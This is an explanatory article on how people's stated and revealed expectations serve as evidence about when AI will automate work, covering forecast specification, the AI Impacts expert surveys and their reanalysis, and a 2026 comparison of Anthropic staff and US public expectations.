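# Stated and revealed expectations of AI automation as evidence about when it will come

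## What stated and revealed expectations are

People's beliefs about when artificial intelligence (AI) will automate human work are one source of evidence about when it will happen. These people include researchers, staff of AI companies, practiced forecasters, and ordinary workers and savers. A stated expectation is what a person says will happen and when, in a survey, interview or forecast. A revealed expectation is a belief that an observer infers from a person's choices, such as how much they save or what they study.

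A 45-year-old bookkeeper might say there is an even chance that AI will do her job within ten years, while still paying into a pension every month. Her answer looks like a forecast of 50% by the end of 2036, but she could mean either that software could keep the books by then or that her employer will have let her go. "An even chance" may also just mean that she has no idea.

The bookkeeper's pension payments are weak evidence of whether she expects AI to take her job, because they fit a 5% chance of automation about as well as a 95% chance. She will want a pension at 67 if AI never takes the job, and she will want one even more if AI takes it when she is 55 and no other wage replaces hers. To stop paying in because of AI, she would need a much stronger belief, such as that AI will make private savings pointless. Elon Musk does believe that AI will make retirement saving obsolete, but in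 the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026), the Wharton professor Olivia Mitchell calls his advice risky. The columnist Allison Schrager expects AI to leave the economy better off, but still thinks people need to save as a hedge against an unknown future.

Research in this field often refers to two groups, insiders and superforecasters. An insider is someone who works at a company that builds leading AI models. Insiders know the technology first-hand and tend to expect a lot from it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that over half of the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think that by 2030 AI will be capable of at least four-fifths of the work they do now. Among US workers, the share was 5%. A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Studies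 use slightly different thresholds for this accuracy, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and even superforecasters are sometimes wrong. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, caution that success on short-term questions may not transfer to unprecedented events many years away.

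### What a forecast has to specify

A milestone is a defined feat or level of automation whose date someone is forecasting. Many survey questions about AI don't contain one. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), 71% of US adults said AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. They would be right whether the net loss was ten thousand jobs or fifty million, and respondents who were certain gave the same answer as those who only leaned that way. The rise is evidence about the public's outlook, but it doesn't give a date for any milestone.

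The bookkeeper's claim is better, and it still leaves a good deal open.

| Part of the forecast | What "AI will do my job" leaves open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Feat or job | Ledger entries only, or also calming an angry client | Every task she does now |
| Standard | Passable work, or work as good as hers | At least as accurate as the median bookkeeper |
| Cost | At any price, or for less than her wage | Cheaper than employing her |
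| Feasibility or adoption | Software could do it, or her employer uses it | Her employer uses it |
| Date | Roughly ten years | By December 31, 2036 |
| Probability | A real 50%, or "no idea" | 50%, after some thought |

A small change in one of these parts can turn one event into another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers about dozens of milestones, including beating the best players of the board game Go after training on no more games than those players have played. The question included the reason for this condition, which was that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The condition turns a milestone that AlphaGo had already met in 2016 into one about how fast a machine learns.

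The same survey's questions also differ in whether they include cost. For whole occupations, machines had to do the job "better and more cheaply than human workers", so a flawless bookkeeping system that costs a million dollars a month would not count. For the laundry milestone, a robot at any price would count if it folded as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee.

When people predict automation, they most often leave out whether they mean the date a machine could do the work (feasibility) or the date employers will use one for it (adoption). Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility. For single tasks they defined it quite generously, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to, so a task can be feasible before anyone has built the machine.

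The gap between the two dates can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of US factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. They conclude that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right. They also note that software spreads through the internet almost at once, which weakens the comparison. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

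AI can take over some of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. In a July 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI, one in five employed US adults said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Workers seem to distinguish between losing tasks and losing jobs. The New Indian Express, in *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*, reported on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected that within a year AI could handle most or nearly all of what they do at work, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. These answers are consistent if the first is read as a judgment about what AI could do rather than a forecast of layoffs.

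### Probabilities over dates

"50% by 2036" is one point in a probability distribution, a full forecast that gives a probability for every date. Suppose a forecaster, Ruth, gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2070. The 50% includes the 10%, so subtracting gives the chance for each period: 10% up to 2030, 40% between 2030 and 2040, 40% between 2040 and 2070, and 10% for later than that or never. Ruth's median is 2040, the date by which she thinks the milestone is as likely to have arrived as not.

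A headline that summarized Ruth's forecast as "AI expected by 2040" would leave out most of what she believes. Omar, another forecaster, gives 1% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 99% by 2070, so his median is the same as hers. But for a student who starts a four-year degree at the end of 2026, the risk that the machine exists by graduation is 10% on Ruth's numbers and 1% on Omar's. Their expectations also differ if the machine hasn't arrived by 2040. Half of Ruth's probability is then left, and a fifth of that half lies beyond 2070, so she should give a 20% chance of waiting more than another thirty years, while Omar should give 2%.

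Medians can also mislead about changes of opinion. Grace and colleagues compared their 2023 survey with a 2016 one on when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date had moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the 10% date had moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Counted from the year of each survey, the 50% date went from 45 years away to 24, and the 10% date from nine years away to four. Both had come closer, but the 10% date had come only five years closer in the seven years between surveys.

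Respondents can't give a considered probability for every year of a century, so these surveys collect three pairs of a year and a probability from each person and estimate the rest. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and climbs toward 100% with a long tail of late dates. They then averaged the curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses some of the three points slightly. Because it always approaches 100%, it also can't represent the view that the event may never happen.

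### From a belief to an answer or a choice

What people say about when AI automation will come depends on what they believe, but also on how the question is worded, how much effort they put into answering, and what motives they have for giving a particular answer. Their choices reflect their beliefs too, along with their preferences, constraints and habits. Inferring the belief from either one requires allowing for these other influences, which is difficult because their size differs from person to person.

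The wording of a question can change the answer even when the event is the same. Grace and colleagues got systematically later dates from respondents who gave a probability for a fixed year than from those who gave a year for a fixed probability. Effort matters too, and the bookkeeper may have put little into her answer of "50%". *What can we learn from the fifties?*, an analysis of a US survey that ran from 1999 to 2001, found that at least 65% of the "50%" answers conveyed no information. A researcher who has only the number can't tell whether hers is one of them. Motive can matter as well, since Sarma and colleagues point out that people with a stake in AI companies may want to shift the prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, because those prices influence what others say about AI.

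The hardest part of inferring a person's expectations from her choice is separating them from her preferences. In the standard economic account, she picks the action *a* that maximizes the sum of *P(s)* × *u(a, s)* over all possible futures *s*, where *P(s)* is how likely she thinks each future is and *u(a, s)* is how much she would value the result of her action in it. An observer sees only *a* and has to infer both *P* and *u*.

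The economist Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, used a laboratory game to show how inferring preferences or expectations from choices can fail. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people like fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (caring only about one's own payoff, or equally about both players') with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. With $12 to split, under his formulas, the selfish proposers offer $3, $6 or $6, depending on their beliefs, and the fair-minded ones offer $6, $6 or $8. Four of the six offer exactly half, so a $6 offer is very little evidence of what the proposer wants or expects.

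Pension saving works the same way, but involves more possible futures. A cautious person who thinks AI will probably take her job may well save the same amount as a relaxed person who thinks it won't.

Constraints can make a choice look like a forecast when it isn't one. Fortune (2026) cited a report in which about 38% of professionals had taken money out of their retirement accounts. Most of the early withdrawals went on emergencies and debt, so they aren't good evidence that these people had stopped believing in a normal retirement. Habit can also mislead, and probably often does. The bookkeeper may have signed a form at 25 and never looked at it again, in which case her payments reflect what she believed twenty years ago.

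Companies' expectations are also hard to infer from their spending. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, which Sarma and colleagues treat as an implicit forecast of what AI will become. But they also give reasons to discount that forecast. A firm may spend because falling behind a rival would be catastrophic, even if it thinks the forecast is unlikely to come true, and it may have few other investments that look as attractive.

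### Why economists preferred choices, and why many began to ask

For much of the twentieth century, economists would have trusted the pension payment and ignored the survey answer. Paul Samuelson had shown in 1938 that you can predict a person's purchases, without asking them anything, by observing what they buy at other prices and incomes. Economists call this approach revealed preference analysis. According to Manski, two episodes then made economists more hostile to questionnaires. In 1946 Fritz Machlup attacked interviewing businessmen about the costs and revenues they expected, and by 1964 Thomas Juster had found that households' verbal assessments of their future finances did little to predict what they bought. Manski looked for the scientific basis of this hostility and found it meager. Economists had treated evidence against vague questions as evidence against all survey questions.

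Samuelson's method of inferring preferences from choices works when people know what their actions will lead to. When they don't, the observer has to make assumptions about their beliefs, and economists usually assumed that those beliefs were correct given the information people had. Manski thought this implausible. Even labor economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so it is odd to assume that teenagers know. A researcher who wrongly assumes that students take their own ability into account may also conclude from their choices that they don't care how schooling affects their earnings.

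The shortcut isn't available with AI, because researchers who study choices to find out what people expect can't begin by assuming what they expect. They have to make assumptions instead about how much people fear risk or value the distant future, and those assumptions are also open to dispute.

By 1966, Juster had proposed asking people how likely they were to buy something, rather than whether they intended to. He reasoned that a shopper who says she intends to buy a car is reporting only that the purchase is more likely than not. His scale ran from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", and the answers predicted purchases better than a plain yes or no. Economists took about 25 years to follow him. In the early 1990s, skeptics told Manski that people would refuse such questions or answer only 0, 50 or 100. Most respondents were willing to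 answer, and they used the whole scale, typically rounding to the nearest 5%.

Researchers can compare numerical probabilities between people, check them for consistency, and later compare them with what happened. This is harder with phrases like "fairly likely", which mean different things to different people. Asking for a number doesn't ensure that people put effort into their answers, though, as the uninformative answers of 50% show. Manski argued for collecting stated expectations alongside data on choices, so that a researcher who knows what a person expects can use the choice to learn what that person wants.

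## Surveys of published AI researchers

AI researchers have been giving dates for human-level machines for more than fifty years. In 1973 the AI pioneer Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, whose estimates split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, polled several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

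AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran the largest of these polls in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The newest answers, from October 2023, are more than three years old. Grace and colleagues published the full analysis in a journal in October 2025, which can make the data look two years newer than they are. AI Impacts does not appear to have published a newer wave, but a different survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has later expert forecasts.

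### Who answered, and what they were asked

The organizers chose people who had recently published, regardless of whether they were famous or had ever said anything about the future. For the first wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on the same two conferences but contacted only a random half of the researchers, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 the organizers added three more conferences and a journal.

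| Wave | Whom they invited | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The wider sample could have changed the results by itself, so Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues. The two groups' 50% dates were three months apart for when machines could do every task and about six years apart for when they could do every job. Even the six-year gap is small next to the changes between waves.

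Each respondent answered only part of the questionnaire. The 2023 version covered 39 individual tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and each person received four of them, so every task has about 250 estimates. Seven of the tasks were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier waves. To find out when respondents thought machines could do everything, the organizers asked one random group about tasks and another about occupations. They also randomized how they asked for dates. Because the groups were random, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the questions rather than the people.

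The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. In both cases the organizers told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." A world in which every hospital still employs surgeons could therefore satisfy both definitions.

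Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts (2022) asked the FAOL group when four jobs would be fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It then asked them to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and to estimate when that would happen. The HLMI group got no such preliminary questions.

### The forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023

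| Forecast | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

These dates are accurate to within a year or two as records of what the respondents said. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in a table.

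The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months before October 2023, during which ChatGPT came out. Among people who received the same style of question in both waves, the typical 50% date came about 12 years closer, with a margin of error from 8 to 17 years, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The 48-year drop for FAOL is much less certain. Only 202 people gave usable answers about FAOL in 2022, and the same comparison gives a drop of 38 years, with a margin from 13 to 62. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) is consistent with expectations having changed little before ChatGPT. Its new respondents put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, not significantly different from the 2016 result, although the survey used a reworded definition.

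The 2017 paper gave numerical dates for the four jobs, but Grace and colleagues show the 2023 dates only as points on a chart. The order of the points still narrows down the dates. For instance, the point for truck driver falls between those for two tasks that respondents placed 12 years away.

| Job | 50% date in the 2016 wave | 50% date in the 2023 wave | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
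| Truck driver | 2027 | about 2035 | almost none |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | between 2031 and 2035 | about 3 years earlier |
| Surgeon | 2053 | later than 2053 | about 6 years earlier |
| AI researcher | about 2096 to 2140, depending on region | later than surgeon, earlier than 2116 | 22 to 25 years earlier |

The last column comes mostly from people who were asked in the fixed-probabilities style, which required them to name a year for a given probability. Automation of three of the four jobs looked further off in 2023 than in 2016. AI researcher was the exception, and AI Impacts put its shift since 2022 at 25 years. Although respondents know this job best, about one in ten of those asked about it in the fixed-probabilities style skipped the question, more than for any other question in the survey.

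The single tasks were mostly much closer. In 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. By 2028 they expected AI that could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or produce a new song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from Taylor Swift's. Grace and colleagues list six tasks that respondents thought would take longer:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
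- replicating a machine learning paper (12 years)
- wiring a new house (17 years)
- researching and writing a machine learning paper (19 years)
- proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years)
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27 years)

Some of the 39 feats have arrived well ahead of these dates.

The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the forecasts for individual tasks were mixed. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. The date for writing bestselling fiction moved earlier, from 2049 in the first wave to about 2030 in the third.

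### Two ways of asking for a date

For every milestone, half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone was feasible to reach each one (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half received three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would be feasible within each (the fixed-years wording). The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in 2016, which the organizers kept so that the waves would match.

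Both wordings measure the same probability curve. A person who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the number of years. In 2023, however, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away (2040), and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047, which neither group gave, comes from weighting the two wordings equally.

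The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates these answers for the 2023 wave. The fixed-probabilities group, asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, gave a median answer of 20 years. The fixed-years group, asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, and its median reached 50% only for the 40-year span. The gap also appears for retail sales, where about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% date no later than 2043, while the fixed-years group's median answer for 2043 was exactly 50%.

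Grace and colleagues found the effect in all three waves, but they don't explain its cause and say they don't know which wording is more accurate. One possible cause is that asking for a 90% date assumes there is one. Someone who thinks HLMI may never come has to write "never" or invent a number, and most people give the kind of answer a form asks for. Asking about fixed years may bias answers the other way, because someone with no firm view can enter low probabilities for all three years and feel cautious. If this is right, asking first whether the milestone will ever happen should shrink the gap. Deciding which wording is more accurate requires outcomes, which the near-term tasks can provide, since a random half of the respondents dated each task in each way.

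The wording does not explain the shift between waves. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 2022 figure for both wordings combined, 37 years.

### Every task in 2047, every job in 2116

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what part of any occupation they couldn't do. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But respondents in 2023 put the two 69 years apart, and the gap was wider in both earlier waves. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But people were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups' average beliefs should have been close.

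Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and they list several candidates. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a collapse to halt research would therefore give later dates for FAOL. This is hard to accept as the main cause, because the HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, while by Adamczewski's calculation the FAOL curve doesn't reach 20% until 2051. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would need to put the chance of science being derailed by 2047 at about 60% or more. Giving both groups the same instruction would test this explanation directly.

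People might also picture physical work when they read "occupation" and screen work when they read "task". That could explain why the date for surgeons fell after HLMI, but it can't easily explain why the date for AI researchers did too, since nearly all their work is on a screen. It also doesn't easily explain which occupations people named as the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs had the most mentions, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, while healthcare had 56. Asking one group about jobs that can be done from home, and another about all jobs, would show how much physical work affects the answers.

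Despite the instruction, respondents may have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, because "automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to employees. Researchers could test this by asking for both dates side by side, so that respondents who expect employers to be slow can say so separately. If the feasibility date for FAOL then moved toward 2047, respondents had misread the original question. The AI researcher result is again hard to square with this explanation, since AI companies would presumably be quick to adopt a machine that did their own research better and more cheaply.

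The explanation that holds up best is that the FAOL group thought about specific jobs first. Before reaching the main question, they had considered four occupations and then searched for the hardest one they could think of. The phrase "every task" is easier to read without thinking of hard examples. This explanation seems psychologically likely and fits the late dates for single jobs, but the surveys can't distinguish it from the possibility that researchers regard a job as more than a bundle of tasks. An experiment could do so by giving half of the HLMI group the same four jobs and the search for the hardest one, then checking whether their dates move later, toward the FAOL dates.

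Grace and colleagues used a third method to estimate a date. They asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then extrapolated linearly. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* credits the method to the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that it gave much later dates than asking directly. The result is weak support for the earlier date, because nobody knows what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. Progress is also probably not linear, since 60% of respondents said that it had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

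### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues cleaned the data before fitting curves. They discarded answers in which the probability fell over time, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. If a respondent typed "2033" instead of a number of years, they recorded it as 10. They entered "never" as 100 million years.

Next, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, the two-number curve described earlier, to each person's three points. They looked for the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between the three stated probabilities and the curve's probabilities at those dates. They then combined the individual curves by averaging their probabilities for each future year. The other obvious choice is to take the median probability for each year.

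Suppose three invented researchers had answered the fixed-probabilities question. For the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, Nadia said 4, 10 and 20 years, Henrik said 20, 50 and 100, and Paul said 40, 100 and 200. Their answers are in the same proportions, so one gamma curve, stretched to different lengths, fits all three. If *m* is the person's 50% answer and *x* = 2.674 × *t* / *m*, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

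*F(t)* = 1 − *e*^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2)

For Henrik at 20 years, *x* is 1.07 and the curve gives 9%, compared with his answer of 10%. At 50 and 100 years, it matches his answers of 50% and 90%. The exact least-squares curve differs slightly, but not enough to matter here.

| Years from the survey | Nadia | Henrik | Paul | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% | 2% |
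| 20 | 90% | 9% | 2% | 34% | 9% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 15% | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

For the same nine answers, the mean curve crosses 50% after about 42 years and the median curve after 50. The curves differ more in the early and late years. At ten years the mean is 17%, nearly all of it from Nadia, while the median is Henrik's 2%. By 100 years the median is higher than the mean, because Paul's doubts lower the mean but don't affect the median.

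If Paul's dates were ten times later, at 400, 1,000 and 2,000 years, the median curve would stay the same, reaching 80% after 80 years, but the mean curve would reach 80% after about 850 years instead of 100. Adamczewski applied the original method to the real FAOL answers, which include many from skeptics like Paul, and got an 80% date of 2843. That date reflects how many respondents doubt that full automation will happen within centuries, not when a typical researcher is fairly confident it will have happened.

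Averaging years instead of probabilities would be worse. Adamczewski found that the mean of the raw 50% answers for FAOL in the fixed-probabilities wording was about 784,000 years, because a few people answered "never".

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reworked the 2023 data for AI Impacts into a single forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

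| Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His calculation with the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years before the published one.

He combined the two questions because he considers them two wordings of the same question, and because readers were choosing between them. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found seven that gave a date for either. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. People who have read that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 were therefore probably not shown the FAOL date of 2116. He pooled the answers, giving the smaller FAOL group the same total weight as the HLMI group.

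One can object that 2073 represents neither group's forecast, since it falls between two very different answers and depends on weighting them equally. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this question undefined or unstable. But he points out that Grace and colleagues already average over the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings, which also produce very different answers, so they can't object on principle to combining questions. His reply is fair as a point about consistency, but it doesn't make the pooled date more accurate, and he has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement.

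His switch from the mean to the median changes the numbers a lot, and he rates his confidence in this choice as very low. He chose the median partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He also considered averaging odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend because it accounts for the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which an ordinary average almost ignores. That method fails on these data because so many people are at or near 0% or 100%, and a single one of them can pull the whole result to the extreme.

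Adamczewski was far more confident about replacing the gamma fit, though that change mattered least. When the gamma curve can't pass through all three of a person's points, the least-squares rule sometimes matches two and misses the third by a wide margin. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of it taking longer from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. He replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass exactly through everyone's points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

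The most useful part of the reanalysis may be how widely it shows the forecasts to vary. The published charts have a narrow band around the average curve, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion, which is much wider. For 2048, a quarter of the curves in Adamczewski's pool give full automation a chance below 1%, and another quarter give it more than 60%. On FAOL alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, with fewer in between, so the average describes a view that few people hold. Respondents may really disagree about how hard the last jobs are to automate, or they may have been answering different questions.

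### Non-response, and whether researchers can forecast

About 85% of the people who received the 2023 survey did not take it. If those who did were unusually excited or worried about AI, the dates they forecast could be biased in a way that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The organizers tried to prevent this by saying in the invitation only that the topic was the future of AI progress, and by offering payment, which draws in people who don't care much about the subject. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a trial in which about 1,000 people were offered $50 and another 1,000 were offered nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone.

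Grace and colleagues then used public information to compare respondents with a sample of non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. The shortage of industry researchers might matter, given how much sooner the staff of one leading lab expect AI to be able to do most of their work. But most of the characteristics they checked had no significant relationship with answers about HLMI, in a survey made up mostly of academics. They also asked respondents how much they had previously thought about when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal", so the sample was not made up mainly of enthusiasts.

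This is decent evidence against a large bias of the kinds they could measure. But they could only look up public facts such as a researcher's citations and employer, not her opinion of AI. Two people with identical careers can differ by a century on FAOL, and if the one with the earlier date is more likely to open the email, comparing careers won't reveal it. The vague invitation is probably the better safeguard, but it gets weaker with each wave, because the emails linked to the earlier surveys, which had been in the news, and many invitees had already taken one.

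The other standing objection is that AI researchers are experts in building AI but have no training in forecasting it. Grace and colleagues accept this. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did worse than crude extrapolation from past trends, and say that AI researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. But they argue that researchers are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it progress. In 2017 they added that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, so there may be trends for an expert to use. They also noted that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a forecast picked at random.

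Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, because overly cautious researchers offset overly hopeful ones, but it doesn't reduce errors that everybody shares. Changing the wording from fixed years to fixed probabilities halved the forecast time to HLMI for a random group of more than 800 people, and surveying 8,000 would only have measured the same effect more precisely. Grace and colleagues count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own forecasts.

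It also isn't clear that the answers draw on technical knowledge. If they did, the most experienced researchers would probably answer differently from the newest ones, but in the first wave neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's HLMI date. The region where they had taken their first degree did. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. By 2023 the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

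Distant dates may be too hard for anyone to predict, but the same people could still be good at predicting near ones, where they can reason from systems they work with and papers they have just read. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected 20 of its 32 tasks to become feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues pointed out at the time that these predictions would make it possible to check how reliable individual experts are. The ten years ended in mid-2026.

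## Surveys and interviews inside AI companies

Relatively few people in industry answered the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although people at AI companies see new models first. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its own staff about the future of AI and asked a large sample of US adults most of the same questions. Sacher and colleagues, who published the comparison in October, wanted to know whether people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how fast its use will spread through the economy.

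### Anthropic's staff and the US public

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper and its appendix, describes how the two polls worked. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US adult population. Anthropic's staff poll drew 1,334 answers in total, with every department represented, and the company did not weight them.

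Both groups predicted when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Separate questions covered how widely people would use AI, how much it would do by itself, how much time it would save, and how long people who lost their jobs would take to find new ones.

| Answer | US public | Anthropic staff |
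|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of own working hours AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The last three rows cover only US adults who have jobs, and the last one only those who use AI at work.

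US adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% of them did, depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Sacher and colleagues left the "don't know" answers out of their percentages. Counting those people as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would lower the public's share from 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap with staff. When Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, the share had risen to 44%, a larger change than chance would normally produce in samples of this size.

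The two groups agree much more about the present. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a professional. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of US adults. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of staff thought so about any task.

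TecnoAndroid takes this as a sign that access to better models doesn't explain the gap, because better access should also change people's view of what AI can do today. That's a fair point, but the same pattern could have other causes.

Staff at AI companies have watched several generations of models arrive, which helps them judge how fast models are improving more than how capable they are now. Staff may also judge today's models more strictly because they see them fail every day. Someone who has never asked a model to run a study may say it can because of a headline.

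US workers in computing, engineering and science thought AI could do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them said 40%. Having a similar job and using AI regularly thus expl ​ain about 12 points of the 47-point gap between the average US worker's estimate and the average Anthropic employee's. The other 35 points probably come from something more specific to the company, such as its unreleased models, the kind of people it hires, or what its employees tell each other.

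Staff are also extrapolating from their own work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that individual employees' output rose after they adopted new AI tools. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reported that the median employee expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. Published AI researchers, asked in 2023 when their own job would be fully automatable, thought the chance would not reach 50% until after 2053. The two forecasts were made three years apart and could both be right, since the last 5% of the work might take decades, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

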